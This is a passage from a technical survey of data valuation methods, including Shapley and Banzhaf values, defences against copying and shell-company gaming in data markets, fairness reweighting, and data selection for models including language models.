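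The sampling rule, greedy active estimation, starts with a few random orders for every point, then always samples the point with the lowest score. Suppose two points have equal values, but their contributions have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. With 1,000 samples to share, the rule gives them 200 and 800 instead of 500 each, which raises the lower score by 60%. The algorithm also learns which subset sizes produce large contributions, samples those sizes more often, and reweights the results to keep the estimates unbiased. Because the first few samples may be unrepresentative, Zhou and colleagues mix the learned sizes with sizes drawn uniformly.

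One test of the rule used 50 examples, each copied once, with 2,000 marginal contributions after the initial orders. The rule gave clearly different estimates to fewer pairs of copies than the other estimators tested. In another test, ten owners supplied credit card data. The average percentage error was 3.9% with ordinary sampling, 2.1% with a moderate mix of learned and uniform sizes, and 10% with learned sizes alone.

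The comparison counts marginal contributions, not trained models. Permutation sampling reuses models between consecutive points in a random order. Sampling chosen points loses this reuse, so its advantage over permutation sampling is probably smaller than it looks. For exact copies, a much simpler remedy is to average their estimates. This leaves the total unchanged and introduces no bias, but it does not help two different records that happen to have the same value.

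### A second name for the same data

An owner can gain by copying data even when Shapley values are computed exactly. Suppose owners A and B hold interchangeable data, and either dataset alone gives the full utility of 1. Each owner gets 1/2. If A submits a copy under a second name, the game has three interchangeable players with 1/3 each, and A collects 2/3. This result violates no Shapley axiom, because symmetry requires equal values for the three names and the game does not include the fact that two of them belong to A.

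Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, call a payment rule replication-robust if an owner's copies never earn more in total than the original did alone. They study submodular games, in which a player's contribution never grows as the subset gets larger, and assume that a copy adds nothing to a subset that already contains the original. The Shapley value is not robust in these games, but the Banzhaf value is. Under Banzhaf, every other player is present with probability 1/2, so if an owner submits the same data twice, each copy appears without the other half the time and earns half the original value. In total, $k$ copies, counting the original, earn $k/2^{k-1}$ times the original value, and this factor never exceeds 1.

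| Names A uses | Shapley: A, B | Banzhaf: A, B | Banzhaf rescaled to sum to 1: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 1/8 | 3/4, 1/4 |

The rule gives up the efficiency axiom, and rescaling the payments to restore their total brings back the whole profit from copying. Even without rescaling, A's copy halves B's payment, so a competitor can harm B at no loss to itself. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that the rule discourages contributors from copying their own data, but doesn't discourage outsiders who own nothing original from copying someone else's. If A is the only owner and an outsider submits A's data, Banzhaf values give each of them 1/2.

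*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps the Shapley value and changes the utility. In one experiment, an honest owner had images of the digits 0 and 8, and another owner had images of 2 and 8 and added four replicas. With accuracy as the utility, the copier's total value rose with every replica and the honest owner's value fell. With the new utility, the honest owner's value stayed equal to the combined value of the copies. These values divide the new score rather than the model's accuracy, so buyers and sellers have to accept that score as what they are trading.

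*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) studies regression markets, where the players supply input features instead of training examples. Penalizing similar features removes the reward for copying, but a spiteful player can still copy a feature to reduce others' payments. The paper requires that copies leave payments unchanged. It achieves this by measuring a feature's effect through intervention, which removes the statistical links that would give a copy credit for the original. Lee and colleagues note that a utility based on intervention is not always available.

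### Splitting a dataset among shell companies

An owner can also profit without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with complementary datasets. A and B are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1/2. A then splits its dataset into two halves, both necessary, and registers them under separate names. Each of the three names is now indispensable and gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3, as in the copying example. So no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also make extra names unprofitable in every game.

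Splitting can also raise an owner's total value when records are substitutes. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. Suppose A and B own two records each, and all four are equally good. One, two, three or four records give utilities of 0.48, 0.72, 0.84 and 0.90. With each owner as a single player, both get 0.45. If B registers its records under two companies, A adds 0.72 when it comes first, 0.36 when it comes second and 0.18 when it comes last. A's value falls to the average of these, 0.42, and B's companies get 0.48 between them. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises the owner's total value on average whenever the gains from extra data shrink, but shrink more and more slowly, as they do here. Formally, the third difference of expected utility has to be positive.

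Their remedy adds a fifth axiom, faithfulness, to group versions of the usual four. It requires that a group's value not depend on how the other owners divide up their data. The only rule that satisfies all five axioms gives each group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. To see why, suppose one group splits into single points while the others stay whole. By faithfulness the other groups keep their values, so by the efficiency axiom the single points' values must add up to what their group had. If the other groups then split too, the first group's points keep their values, and in a game of single points the ordinary axioms make these the Shapley values.

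Under this rule, A and B get 0.45 each, however many companies they register. In the example with indispensable halves, if each half counts as one data point, A gets 2/3 from the start and gains nothing by splitting. The impossibility result does not apply to this rule because its players are data points, which do not change when an owner adds names.

Adding up separately estimated values would also add up their errors, so Lee and colleagues estimate the total directly. If a group owns a share $\alpha$ of the $N$ points, its value is approximately

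$$\alpha\,[v(D)-v(\emptyset)]+\frac{N}{N-1}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{N-1}\Delta_s.$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the average gain in utility from replacing one outsider with a group member in a subset of size $s$, when the group has about its usual share of the subset. The first term is the group's proportional share, and the sum corrects it for quality. If a group has 30 of 100 points, the total utility is 0.8 and $\Delta_s$ is a constant 0.001, the group's value is $0.24+0.021=0.261$. The approximation is poor for small subsets, so for those the algorithm samples every possible number of group members.

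For groups that own a fixed share of the data, the number of utility evaluations grows like $N$ times a power of $\log N$, compared with roughly $N^2$ for adding up individual estimates. The analysis assumes that the effect of two points on each other fades quickly as subsets grow. In an artificial game with 64 to 256 players and known values, the method had the lowest error overall when limited to 20,000 evaluations, though the test involved no model training.

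Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 30 logos from each of four brands, then split the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10. When the groups were the players, the split raised Google's and Sprite's shares so much that they exceeded Vodafone's even for generated Vodafone logos. The shares under the faithful rule barely changed.

The rule does not deter copying, which Lee and colleagues leave as an open problem. In one respect it makes copying more attractive, because an owner with two copies of a record gets twice as much as an owner with one when the records are the players. By contrast, an owner gains nothing by duplicating records within its own dataset when whole datasets are the players.

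### Merging copies before valuing them

Burnat and Davidson handle copying by again changing the players, this time to clusters of submitted items. They link items that look like copies of each other, merge linked items into clusters, keep one representative of each, and compute Shapley values for the clusters. Each cluster's value then goes to the accounts that contributed to it.

They tested this on an artificial classification task with eight providers of 60 examples each. The table gives the attacker's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received by acting honestly.

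| Attack | Shapley over accounts | Banzhaf over accounts | Shapley over clusters of similar items | Shapley with ownership known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Extra accounts with exact copies | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When a contributor splits a dataset into pieces that do not overlap, measuring similarity between the pieces cannot reveal the split. Detecting it requires evidence about ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks.

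Clustering also requires a similarity threshold, and the right one depends on the data. For CIFAR-10 images, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies. For news texts, near-copies had a similarity of only about 0.92, so thresholds above that could miss them. A threshold that is too loose merges data from unrelated, honest contributors. On the artificial task, the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84 at a threshold of 0.85, higher than without clustering.

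Dividing a cluster's value is also difficult. If B's data in the copying example are different but equally useful photographs, A's two copies form one cluster and B's data another, and each owner gets 1/2. If B's data are identical to A's, all three submissions fall into one cluster, and sharing its value equally among the names gives A 2/3, as before.

### Data that came first

Where there are trustworthy records of which data came first, they offer another answer to copying. Asymmetric Data Shapley, which Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, drops the symmetry between original data and later or derived data. It sorts the points into ordered groups $G_1,\dots,G_Q$ and gives each point its Shapley value within its own group, with all earlier groups already in the training set. If $U$ is the union of the earlier groups, a point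 $i$ in group $G$ gets

$$\phi_i=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\binom{|G|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(U\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(U\cup S)\bigr].$$

The values in each group add up to what that group adds to the earlier groups. An original record worth 1 therefore keeps that value when someone appends a copy in a later group, and the copy gets 0.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to services. Suppose a dataset gives a utility of 0.70 and checking its labels adds 0.10. The ordinary Shapley value needs a utility for label checking without any data. If that utility is zero, the data get 0.75 and the checker gets 0.05. The ordered version does not need this utility, and gives the data 0.70 and the checker 0.10.

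The allocation experiments mostly confirm the definition. In 100 artificial markets, the original owners' share under Data Shapley fell to half after one round of copies and to a third after two, while their ordered values did not change. A data selection test is more informative. In this test, an organisation already owned a set of original examples and ranked derived ones, such as slightly rotated images, by how much they would add. On three datasets, the ordered values generally led to better models than Data Shapley, leave-one-out (LOO) or random choice. This makes sense because the organisation would always train on its own data as well.

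In another experiment, on buying datasets one at a time to fine-tune language models, the ordered values beat LOO. But the three datasets on offer in each round formed a single group, so the ordered values were ordinary Shapley values computed from the current model. The result therefore gives little evidence about the benefit of ordering the data.

The main objection is that someone has to choose the order, and a great deal of money can depend on it. Swapping two adjacent groups $G$ and $G'$ moves the amount

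$$\bigl|v(U\cup G)+v(U\cup G')-v(U)-v(U\cup G\cup G')\bigr|$$

from one to the other. For two interchangeable datasets worth 1, this is the entire value. If A and B collected such data independently and A registered a day earlier, ordering them by date would pay A everything. For two datasets that are useless apart, the order matters just as much, but the later one gets everything. Ordering therefore protects the original owner against copies and works against anyone whose data become useful only in combination with something later.

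Zheng and colleagues recommend taking the order from production records and fixing it before anyone sees the payments. If the records allow several orders, they average over them or report the range of values. For two single points, averaging over both orders gives the ordinary Shapley value.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* combines a fixed order with adjustable weights, which can reflect how much the buyer trusts each source, and varies the weights to see how much the values change. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, allow priorities that conflict or form cycles by penalising violations instead of forbidding them. They valued a set of language models using people's preferences between the models' answers, and the values differed substantially depending on how they balanced the priorities. They conclude that such valuation "is not a one-button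 operation". None of these methods can detect whether an owner has lied about what came first.

### Fair decisions by the trained model

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) proposes FairShap, in which fairness concerns the people the model judges, not the owners of its data. One of its measures is equal opportunity, which requires the model to approve the same share of each group among people who deserve a positive decision, such as borrowers who would repay. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between these shares.

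FairShap starts from KNN-Shapley, which gives the contribution $\Phi_{ij}$ of training point $i$ to the correct classification of each validation example $j$. Averaging $\Phi_{ij}$ over the deserving members of one group gives the point's contribution to that group's approval rate. The difference between two groups' averages is the point's contribution to the gap between their rates. If women have the lower rate, a training point that raises the rate for men by 0.002 and the rate for women by 0.005 narrows the gap by 0.003.

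Records that narrow the gap get more weight in training. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver rescale the contributions to run from 0 to 1, then scale them again so that the average weight is 1. The validation examples can come from a small, balanced dataset even if the training data are biased.

The experiments used boosted decision trees on three standard datasets, on credit risk, income and reoffending, and the results are averages over 50 random splits. The table compares FairShap with two alternatives, no weighting and an older method that gives the same weight to everyone who shares a group and label.

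| Dataset and attribute | Gap: none | Gap: group weights | Gap: FairShap | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: group weights | Accuracy: FairShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.683 |
| German credit, age | 0.224 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.704 | 0.684 | 0.685 |
| Adult income, sex | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Adult income, race | 0.164 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.802 |
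| COMPAS reoffending, sex | 0.158 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.661 |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 0.184 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.650 |

FairShap greatly reduced the gap and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. On the income and reoffending data, however, group weights, which require only counting, did almost as well. FairShap's advantage was clearest on the credit data, but accuracy understates the loss in performance there. When the attribute was age, macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, fell from 0.524 to 0.373. Part of the improvement in the gap may come from the model giving nearly everyone the same prediction, which keeps gaps small but is of little use to a lender.

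Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver also report that FairShap made a second measure, equalised odds, 93 times smaller on the credit data, reducing it from 0.185 to 0.002. The ratio means very little, because the 0.002 has an uncertainty of 0.031. Their formula also averages two signed differences between men and women, one in correct approvals and one in wrong approvals, so a model that favours men in the first and women in the second could get a perfect score of zero.

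### Several defensible utilities

Every remedy so far takes the utility as given. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* argues that reasonable people can choose different utilities for the same model and get very different values. It considers three such choices:

- Very small subsets may be too small to train a sensible model. An analyst could train one anyway, or give all subsets below some size the score of an untrained model.
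- A regression can be scored by its mean squared error or by the square root of that error. Both scores always prefer the same model.
- A classifier's score depends on the relative cost of false alarms, which people rarely know exactly.

A small example shows how the second choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose three points $i$, $j$ and $k$ produce these errors:

| Training set | Mean squared error | Square root |
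|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 100 | 10 |
| $j$ | 81 | 9 |
| $i$ and $k$ | 4 | 2 |
| $j$ and $k$ | 16 | 4 |

With three points, the difference between the Shapley values of $i$ and $j$ is half the sum of two differences in score, one when each point is used alone and one when each is paired with $k$. With squared error, $i$ scores 19 worse than $j$ alone and 12 better with $k$, so $j$'s value is higher by 3.5. With its square root, $i$ scores 1 worse alone and 2 better with $k$, so $i$'s value is higher by 0.5.

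A dishonest valuator can search for the most favourable utility with little extra computation. The valuator needs to compute the average contribution at each subset size only once, and can then try every cut-off for small subsets. The weight on false alarms is even easier to exploit. The score is the rate of correct positive predictions minus this weight times the rate of false alarms, so a group's total value changes linearly with the weight, and the best choice for the group is always at one end of the permitted range.

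The paper's experiments cover three classification and two regression datasets. On a credit dataset, changing the cut-off for small subsets, up to 10% of the data, could shift the median record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some by up to 15 times. Banzhaf rankings were much more stable under this change, because they give little weight to small subsets, but about as unstable as Shapley rankings under the other two changes. Across all the datasets, 2% to 5% of the records could move in or out of the lowest-valued tenth, which equals a fifth to a half of the number of records that someone cleaning the data would discard. Since the values came from sampling, some of this movement may be noise.

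The best reply is that the parties can settle these choices before anyone computes a value. The axioms leave the choice of game open, and a buyer who knows how much money a smaller error is worth can use that to choose between squared error and its square root. A buyer who knows what false alarms cost can likewise take that into account when choosing the score. For small subsets, Lee and colleagues suggest adding records with shuffled labels until the subset reaches a minimum size, so that the score rises gradually as real data replace noise. Someone must still choose the minimum, but its effect is less abrupt than that of a cut-off. LOO ignores small subsets, and its ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the score, but it fails when data are redundant.

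Agreeing on a utility in advance stops a valuator from searching afterwards for one that suits it better. But the agreed utility may still be the wrong one, and a party that already holds the data could run the search before proposing terms. The other parties can protect themselves by using the same algorithm to check how much each owner's payment could change across the utilities they consider reasonable.

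## Tests on finding bad data and choosing training subsets

A method can be good at finding bad data but bad at choosing a small training set, so comparisons have to evaluate the two tasks separately. Finding bad data only requires ranking the faulty points near the bottom, whereas a small training set needs points near the top that also work well together.

### Finding bad data

In the 2021 conference version of *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia and colleagues tested whether KNN-Shapley can replace values that require retraining. They compared it with TMC-Shapley, G-Shapley and leave-one-out (LOO) on five tasks. One task was finding wrong labels, for which they trained a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing with 10% of the labels flipped. KNN-Shapley found the wrong labels fastest, and all three Shapley-based methods did better than LOO.

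Part of the surrogate's lead may come from better features rather than from Shapley values. The surrogate measured similarity with features from MobileNet, a network pretrained on a large image collection, while the other methods valued the pictures for the small network. The results hardly changed on the tasks where Jia and colleagues tried four other pretrained networks.

Another task was to adapt data to a new domain. Jia and colleagues valued 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection (MNIST) by how much they helped on another (USPS), then trained only on the digits with positive values. Accuracy on USPS rose from 31.7% to 47.0% with KNN-Shapley and to 44.9% with TMC-Shapley, but fell to 29.4% with LOO. In the other direction, from USPS to MNIST, the two Shapley methods raised accuracy from 23.4% to 29.8% and 29.6%.

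Watermarks were harder to find. These are odd training images with labels chosen by the model's owner, who can later use them to prove ownership. In a test on 10,000 images of digits, 10% of which were watermarks, the average KNN-Shapley value did not separate watermarks from ordinary images, because both had low values on some validation images. Jia and colleagues instead scored each training image by its highest value on any single validation image. This worked better than every other method they tried, probably because an ordinary image greatly helps the model classify at least a few validation images, while a watermark helps with none.

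Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, compared eleven methods under one protocol. They valued 1,000 training points at a time, used logistic regression wherever the method allowed it, and repeated each experiment 50 times. In two tests, they corrupted 5% to 20% of the points by flipping labels or adding random noise to the features. They then split the values into two clusters and flagged the points in the lower cluster as bad. In the other two tests, they flipped 20% of the labels, then either removed points from the highest value down or built a training set from the lowest value up. A good ranking gives low accuracy in both cases. The table shows how they rated each method relative to random scores.

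| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Removing the best first | Adding the worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, KNN-Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Data Banzhaf, LOO, influence functions | no better | no better | better | better |
| AME (sparse regression on subset scores) | no better | no better | much better | better |
| LAVA (distance between training and validation data) | no better | much better | better | better |
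| DVRL (weights learned by reinforcement learning) | better | no better | better | much better |
| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |

Data-OOB (Kwon and Zou, 2023) is the best method for finding wrong labels, though it is not a Shapley value. It uses bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data, each leaving out about 37% of the points. A point's score is the share of models trained without it that predict its label correctly, so the method needs no validation set. On a physics dataset with 20% wrong labels, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for KNN-Shapley, the second best, and 0.29 for random scores.

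But Data-OOB often did worse than random selection when Jiang and colleagues removed the highest-valued points first, probably because it gives its top scores to easy points. If a photograph looks like hundreds of others in its class, every model trained without it still predicts its label correctly, so it scores high, but removing it does little harm because the similar photographs remain.

Data Banzhaf's poor results in *OpenDataVal* show how it performs with only 1,000 trained models, and are much weaker evidence about the value itself. The benchmark used those models to estimate the values of 1,000 points. If the scores of models trained on random halves of the data have a standard deviation of 0.02, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.0013, which is larger than the average Shapley value can be. In Li and Yu's tests, which used 400,000 model evaluations, Data Banzhaf was much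 better than Data Shapley at finding wrong labels.

The benchmark's version of Data Shapley is also unusual in that it stops going through a random order once ten additions have barely changed the accuracy. This can happen early because accuracy changes in steps, and most of the sampled contributions then come from small subsets, as they do in Beta Shapley. That may explain why the two methods performed similarly in this benchmark, although Kwon and Zou found Beta Shapley clearly better at finding wrong labels.

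KNN-Shapley and LAVA were by far the fastest, and Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were the slowest. Someone who wants to find wrong labels has little reason to start with a retraining-based Shapley value, at least when the errors are random flips. None of these label tests used real errors.

*OpenDataVal* also evaluates the choice of training data less thoroughly than its four tests might imply. Adding the worst points first mostly measures whether a method can find bad points. Removing the best points first rewards finding helpful ones, but with 20% of the labels wrong, a method can do well just by ranking clean points above mislabelled ones. Neither test measures whether a method can choose a small subset of clean data that trains a good model.

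### Equal values, different subsets

Top-$m$ selection, the usual way to choose $m$ training points, takes those with the highest values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* gives an example in which the values hold too little information to guide this choice. Three clients hold training data, and the validation set covers three sources equally. In one case, each client has data from a different source. In another, clients 1 and 2 both have the same two sources, and client 3 has the third. The first two rows below show these cases. This report adds the third row, a case built the same way in which clients 1 and 2 are useful only together.

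| Utility of | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different data | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 hold the same data | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 need each other | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in all three rows. But clients 1 and 2 are as good a pair as clients 1 and 3 in the first row, a worse pair in the second, and a better pair in the third. Someone who knows only the values cannot tell which pair to choose.

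The rows differ by multiples of a game in which every client's Shapley value is zero. The game assigns a subset the value 1 if it contains exactly one of clients 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. In a random order, client 1 adds 1 if it arrives before client 2 and subtracts 1 if it arrives after, so its average contribution is zero. The same holds for client 2, and client 3 never changes the subset's value. Adding a third of this game to the first row gives the second row, and subtracting a third gives the third row.

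The general proof uses a game of this kind for any group of two or more points. For any two different subsets $S_1$ and $S_2$ (neither empty nor the full dataset), adding some such game to the utility changes the difference between their utilities without changing any Shapley value. Adding or subtracting enough of it can therefore make either subset better. Any rule that uses only the Shapley values to decide, possibly at random, which subset is better has a lowest chance of being right over all utilities for which $S_1$ is at least as good, and another over all utilities for which $S_2$ is better. These two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. The result also holds for LOO and Data Banzhaf.

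This is a worst case over all possible utilities, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce, so it does not imply that top-$m$ selection is usually as bad as guessing. It also applies only to someone who has kept just the final values. Anyone who estimated them by permutation sampling has already measured thousands of subsets and could use those scores directly.

### When the top of the ranking is the best subset

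*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* identifies two conditions under which top-$m$ selection is optimal. The first applies to a mixture of clean and bad data in which replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever the rest of the subset. Every clean point then has at least as high a Shapley value as every bad one. If there are $k$ clean points, we can turn any subset of size $k$ into the full clean set by swapping its bad points for clean ones, without lowering the utility. Taking the top $k$ is therefore optimal. The guarantee covers only subsets of size $k$, and it doesn't help in choosing among the clean points.

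The second condition covers every size. It requires the utility to be an increasing function of a sum of fixed weights,

$$v(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr).$$

Points with larger weights are then better whichever other points they are combined with, and the Shapley values rank them correctly. One example is a kernel classifier, in which each training point casts a vote weighted by its similarity to a single validation example. The classifier gets that example right exactly when the total weight of the votes for the correct label at least equals the total weight of the votes against it.

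The duplicate example, with interchangeable points $a$ and $b$ and a different point $c$, does not have this form. The weight of $b$ would have to be larger than that of $c$ because $b$ scores more on its own, but also smaller because $a$ and $c$ together score more than $a$ and $b$. No fixed weights can meet both conditions, and top-$m$ selection picks the wrong pair.

To test the theory, the researchers took 200 training points from each of several datasets, flipped different shares of the labels, and estimated Data Shapley from 40,000 trained models. They also drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and best accuracy. On clean data, the top-valued points did slightly better or worse than the average random subset, and far worse than the best one. When many labels were flipped, the top-valued points matched or beat the best of the 50,000 subsets.

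The last result is not very surprising. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a random half of 200 points almost always includes some errors, so a method that only leaves out the mislabeled points can beat every random draw. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, which makes all the selected subsets look better than they would on new data.

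One proposed check reuses the trained models. It fits an increasing function of a weighted sum to the subset scores and measures the misfit. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, a smaller misfit was associated with better selection. When the misfit was large, top-$m$ selection worked only some of the time. The check can be used on noisier or cleaner versions of one dataset, but not to rank unrelated datasets, because it is unreliable across different kinds of data.

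The paper also gives an upper bound on the misfit, based on how strongly the scores of overlapping subsets correlate. The first subset is a random half of the data, and the second is made from it by flipping each point in or out with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. If their scores have correlation $r$, the misfit is at most $(1-r)/(1-\rho^2)$ of the variance in the scores. Because $r$ can never exceed $\rho$, the bound is always more than half the variance, so it cannot show that the fit is good. In the experiments, however, the bound and the misfit move together.

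### Diminishing returns

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, explain the same failures by how quickly extra data lose their usefulness. Assume that adding a point never lowers the utility, that its contribution never grows as the subset gets larger, and that $v(\emptyset)=0$. The curvature is

$$c=1-\min_i\frac{v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})}{v(\{i\})}.$$

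Curvature compares how much a point adds when it is added last with how much it adds alone. A curvature of 0 means that each point adds the same amount regardless of which points were added before it, and a curvature of 1 means that at least one point adds nothing when it is added last.

Under these assumptions, the top $m$ points by any semivalue have a utility of at least $(1-c)^2$ times that of the best subset of size $m$. The argument takes two steps:

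1. Every contribution of point $i$ lies between $(1-c)\,v(\{i\})$ and $v(\{i\})$. A semivalue is an average of contributions, so it lies in the same range.
2. The utility of the chosen subset is therefore at least $1-c$ times the sum of its values. That sum is at least as large as the sum for the best subset, which in turn is at least $1-c$ times the best subset's utility.

With $c=0.1$, top-$m$ selection is guaranteed to reach 81% of the best utility, and with $c=0.5$ only 25%. The guarantee is much weaker for real datasets. If contributions fell as $1/k$ with subset size, the last of 1,000 points would add a thousandth of what it adds alone, and the guarantee would be one millionth of the best utility. The duplicate example has $c=1$ and no guarantee, yet top-$m$ selection still reaches 0.6 out of a possible 0.8. The bound holds equally for LOO, so it is no reason to prefer one semivalue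 to another. Chi and colleagues consider it more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

They also tested the idea by blending each point's features with the average of its class, which makes points easier to substitute for one another. When Data Shapley selected the data, average accuracy fell from 0.738 with no blending to 0.595 with full blending, and Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf ended at about the same level. This fits the theory, but blending also removes information from the training data, so accuracy would probably fall under any selection rule.

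Their more informative test compared existing methods with the true optimum. On very small problems, they searched through all subsets to find the order of adding points that gives the highest average accuracy over all sizes. The best existing method fell short of this optimum by 8% to 24% on eight datasets. Data Shapley came closest on three of the datasets, Beta Shapley on two, and random selection on one.

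Chi and colleagues replace the model with a coverage score. A training point covers a validation point if they have the same label and lie within a chosen distance of each other. A subset's score is the share of validation points it covers. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the training point that covers the most uncovered validation points. A duplicate of a chosen point covers nothing new, so the algorithm ranks it low. The greedy algorithm always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

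The gains were clearest for small subsets. On handwritten digits, the method reached 80% accuracy with 25 points, while the others needed nearly twice as many. With 500 points, its accuracy averaged 0.828 over the eight datasets, compared with 0.820 for Data Shapley, and random selection came second on three of them.

The paper's results also suggest that Data Shapley had too few samples in these tests. Chi and colleagues used each method's values to predict the accuracy of random subsets. The mean squared error was 0.019 for the coverage score and 2.4 for Data Shapley, while always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Values that add up to predictions this inaccurate are probably mostly sampling noise, and exact Shapley values might have selected data better.

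### Values for each validation example

NASH, by Tian and colleagues, keeps the Shapley values but changes how they are used to select training points, because a single number per point doesn't show which validation examples the point helps with. In the duplicate example, suppose there are ten validation examples. Models trained on $a$ or $b$ get the same six right, a model trained on $c$ gets two others right, and no subset gets the last two right. Valuing the points separately for each validation example gives this table.

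| Validation examples | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that $a$ or $b$ gets right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two that $c$ gets right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two that no subset gets right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The separate values show that $a$ and $b$ make the same contribution and that $c$ makes a different one. Averaging the values loses this information. By linearity, the averages are the ordinary Data Shapley values for accuracy, so choosing the subset whose averages have the highest sum is top-$m$ selection again.

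NASH therefore adds up the values for each validation example and passes each total through a curve that flattens out. Let $\phi_{iu}$ be the value of training point $i$ for validation example $u$. NASH looks for the subset $M$ of size $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_u\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_{iu}\Bigr).$$

A validation example with a low total contributes a large term, so the method gains most from adding points that help examples the chosen points do not yet help. It picks points greedily, one at a time.

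With $\lambda=5$, NASH first takes $a$. Leaving out the two hopeless examples, the sum would then be 2.04 after adding $b$ and 0.51 after adding $c$, so NASH takes $c$ and finds the best pair. With $\lambda$ below about 1.4, however, the curve is too close to a straight line, and NASH takes both duplicates. Tian and colleagues found that NASH beat top-$m$ selection over a wide range of $\lambda$ values.

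NASH justifies the curve by assuming that each training point either only helps or only harms a given validation example. The model should then get the example right once the example's total passes some threshold. The thresholds are unknown, so NASH treats them as random and assumes that the probability of having passed one follows the shape of a learning curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

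In a test with 200 training points, only about 0.025% of sampled contributions broke the assumption for the median point. This is weak support, because one point rarely changes a prediction, and a contribution of zero never counts as a violation. The theoretical guarantee is weaker still, so the case for NASH rests on its experiments. For choosing 400 of 2,000 points, the reported chance of a wrong inference from the total is about 0.4%, but putting the paper's listed inputs into its own formula gives about 50%. The proof also treats the choices of individual points as independent after fixing whether the prediction is right, but fixing this makes them dependent.

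Those experiments cover clean and noisy data. With logistic regression on 200 training points, and with BERT and Llama-2-7B on up to 8,530 film reviews or sentence pairs, NASH did better than top-$m$ selection at every size in the main tests. FreeShap, the kernel method that avoids fine-tuning, provided the values for the language models. When Tian and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels, ordinary Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as expected, but still trailed NASH. NASH also improved selection with Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley, although values that give more weight to large subsets still did badly.

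Calculating a separate value for each validation example takes almost no extra model training, because each trained model already makes a prediction for every validation example. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 points with 5,000 validation examples took 53 seconds. But the separate values are noisier than their average. Tian and colleagues also measured success by validation accuracy, and NASH picks points to correct predictions on individual validation examples, so some of its lead may disappear on new data, especially with small validation sets.

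### Choosing data for language models

The largest dataset in the NASH experiments had only 25,000 labelled film reviews, while developers who fine-tune a language model on instructions may have hundreds of thousands of examples to choose from. They usually use gradients to select them. LESS (Xia et al., 2024) fine-tunes the model briefly, then ranks training examples by how closely their gradients align with those of a few examples of the target task. First-order In-Run Data Shapley uses nearly the same quantity, but sums dot products over the updates of a real training run. In-Run values helped filter the training text of GPT-2.

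Gradients also change with wording and formatting. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the same target examples that differed only in wording or formatting. For each version, they used the methods to select the best 5% of a pool of instructions. They measured the similarity between two subsets by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in at least one.

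| Average similarity | LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, five tasks | 48% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, five tasks | 40% | 36% | 49% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, commonsense task (HellaSwag) only | 23% | 28% | 49% |

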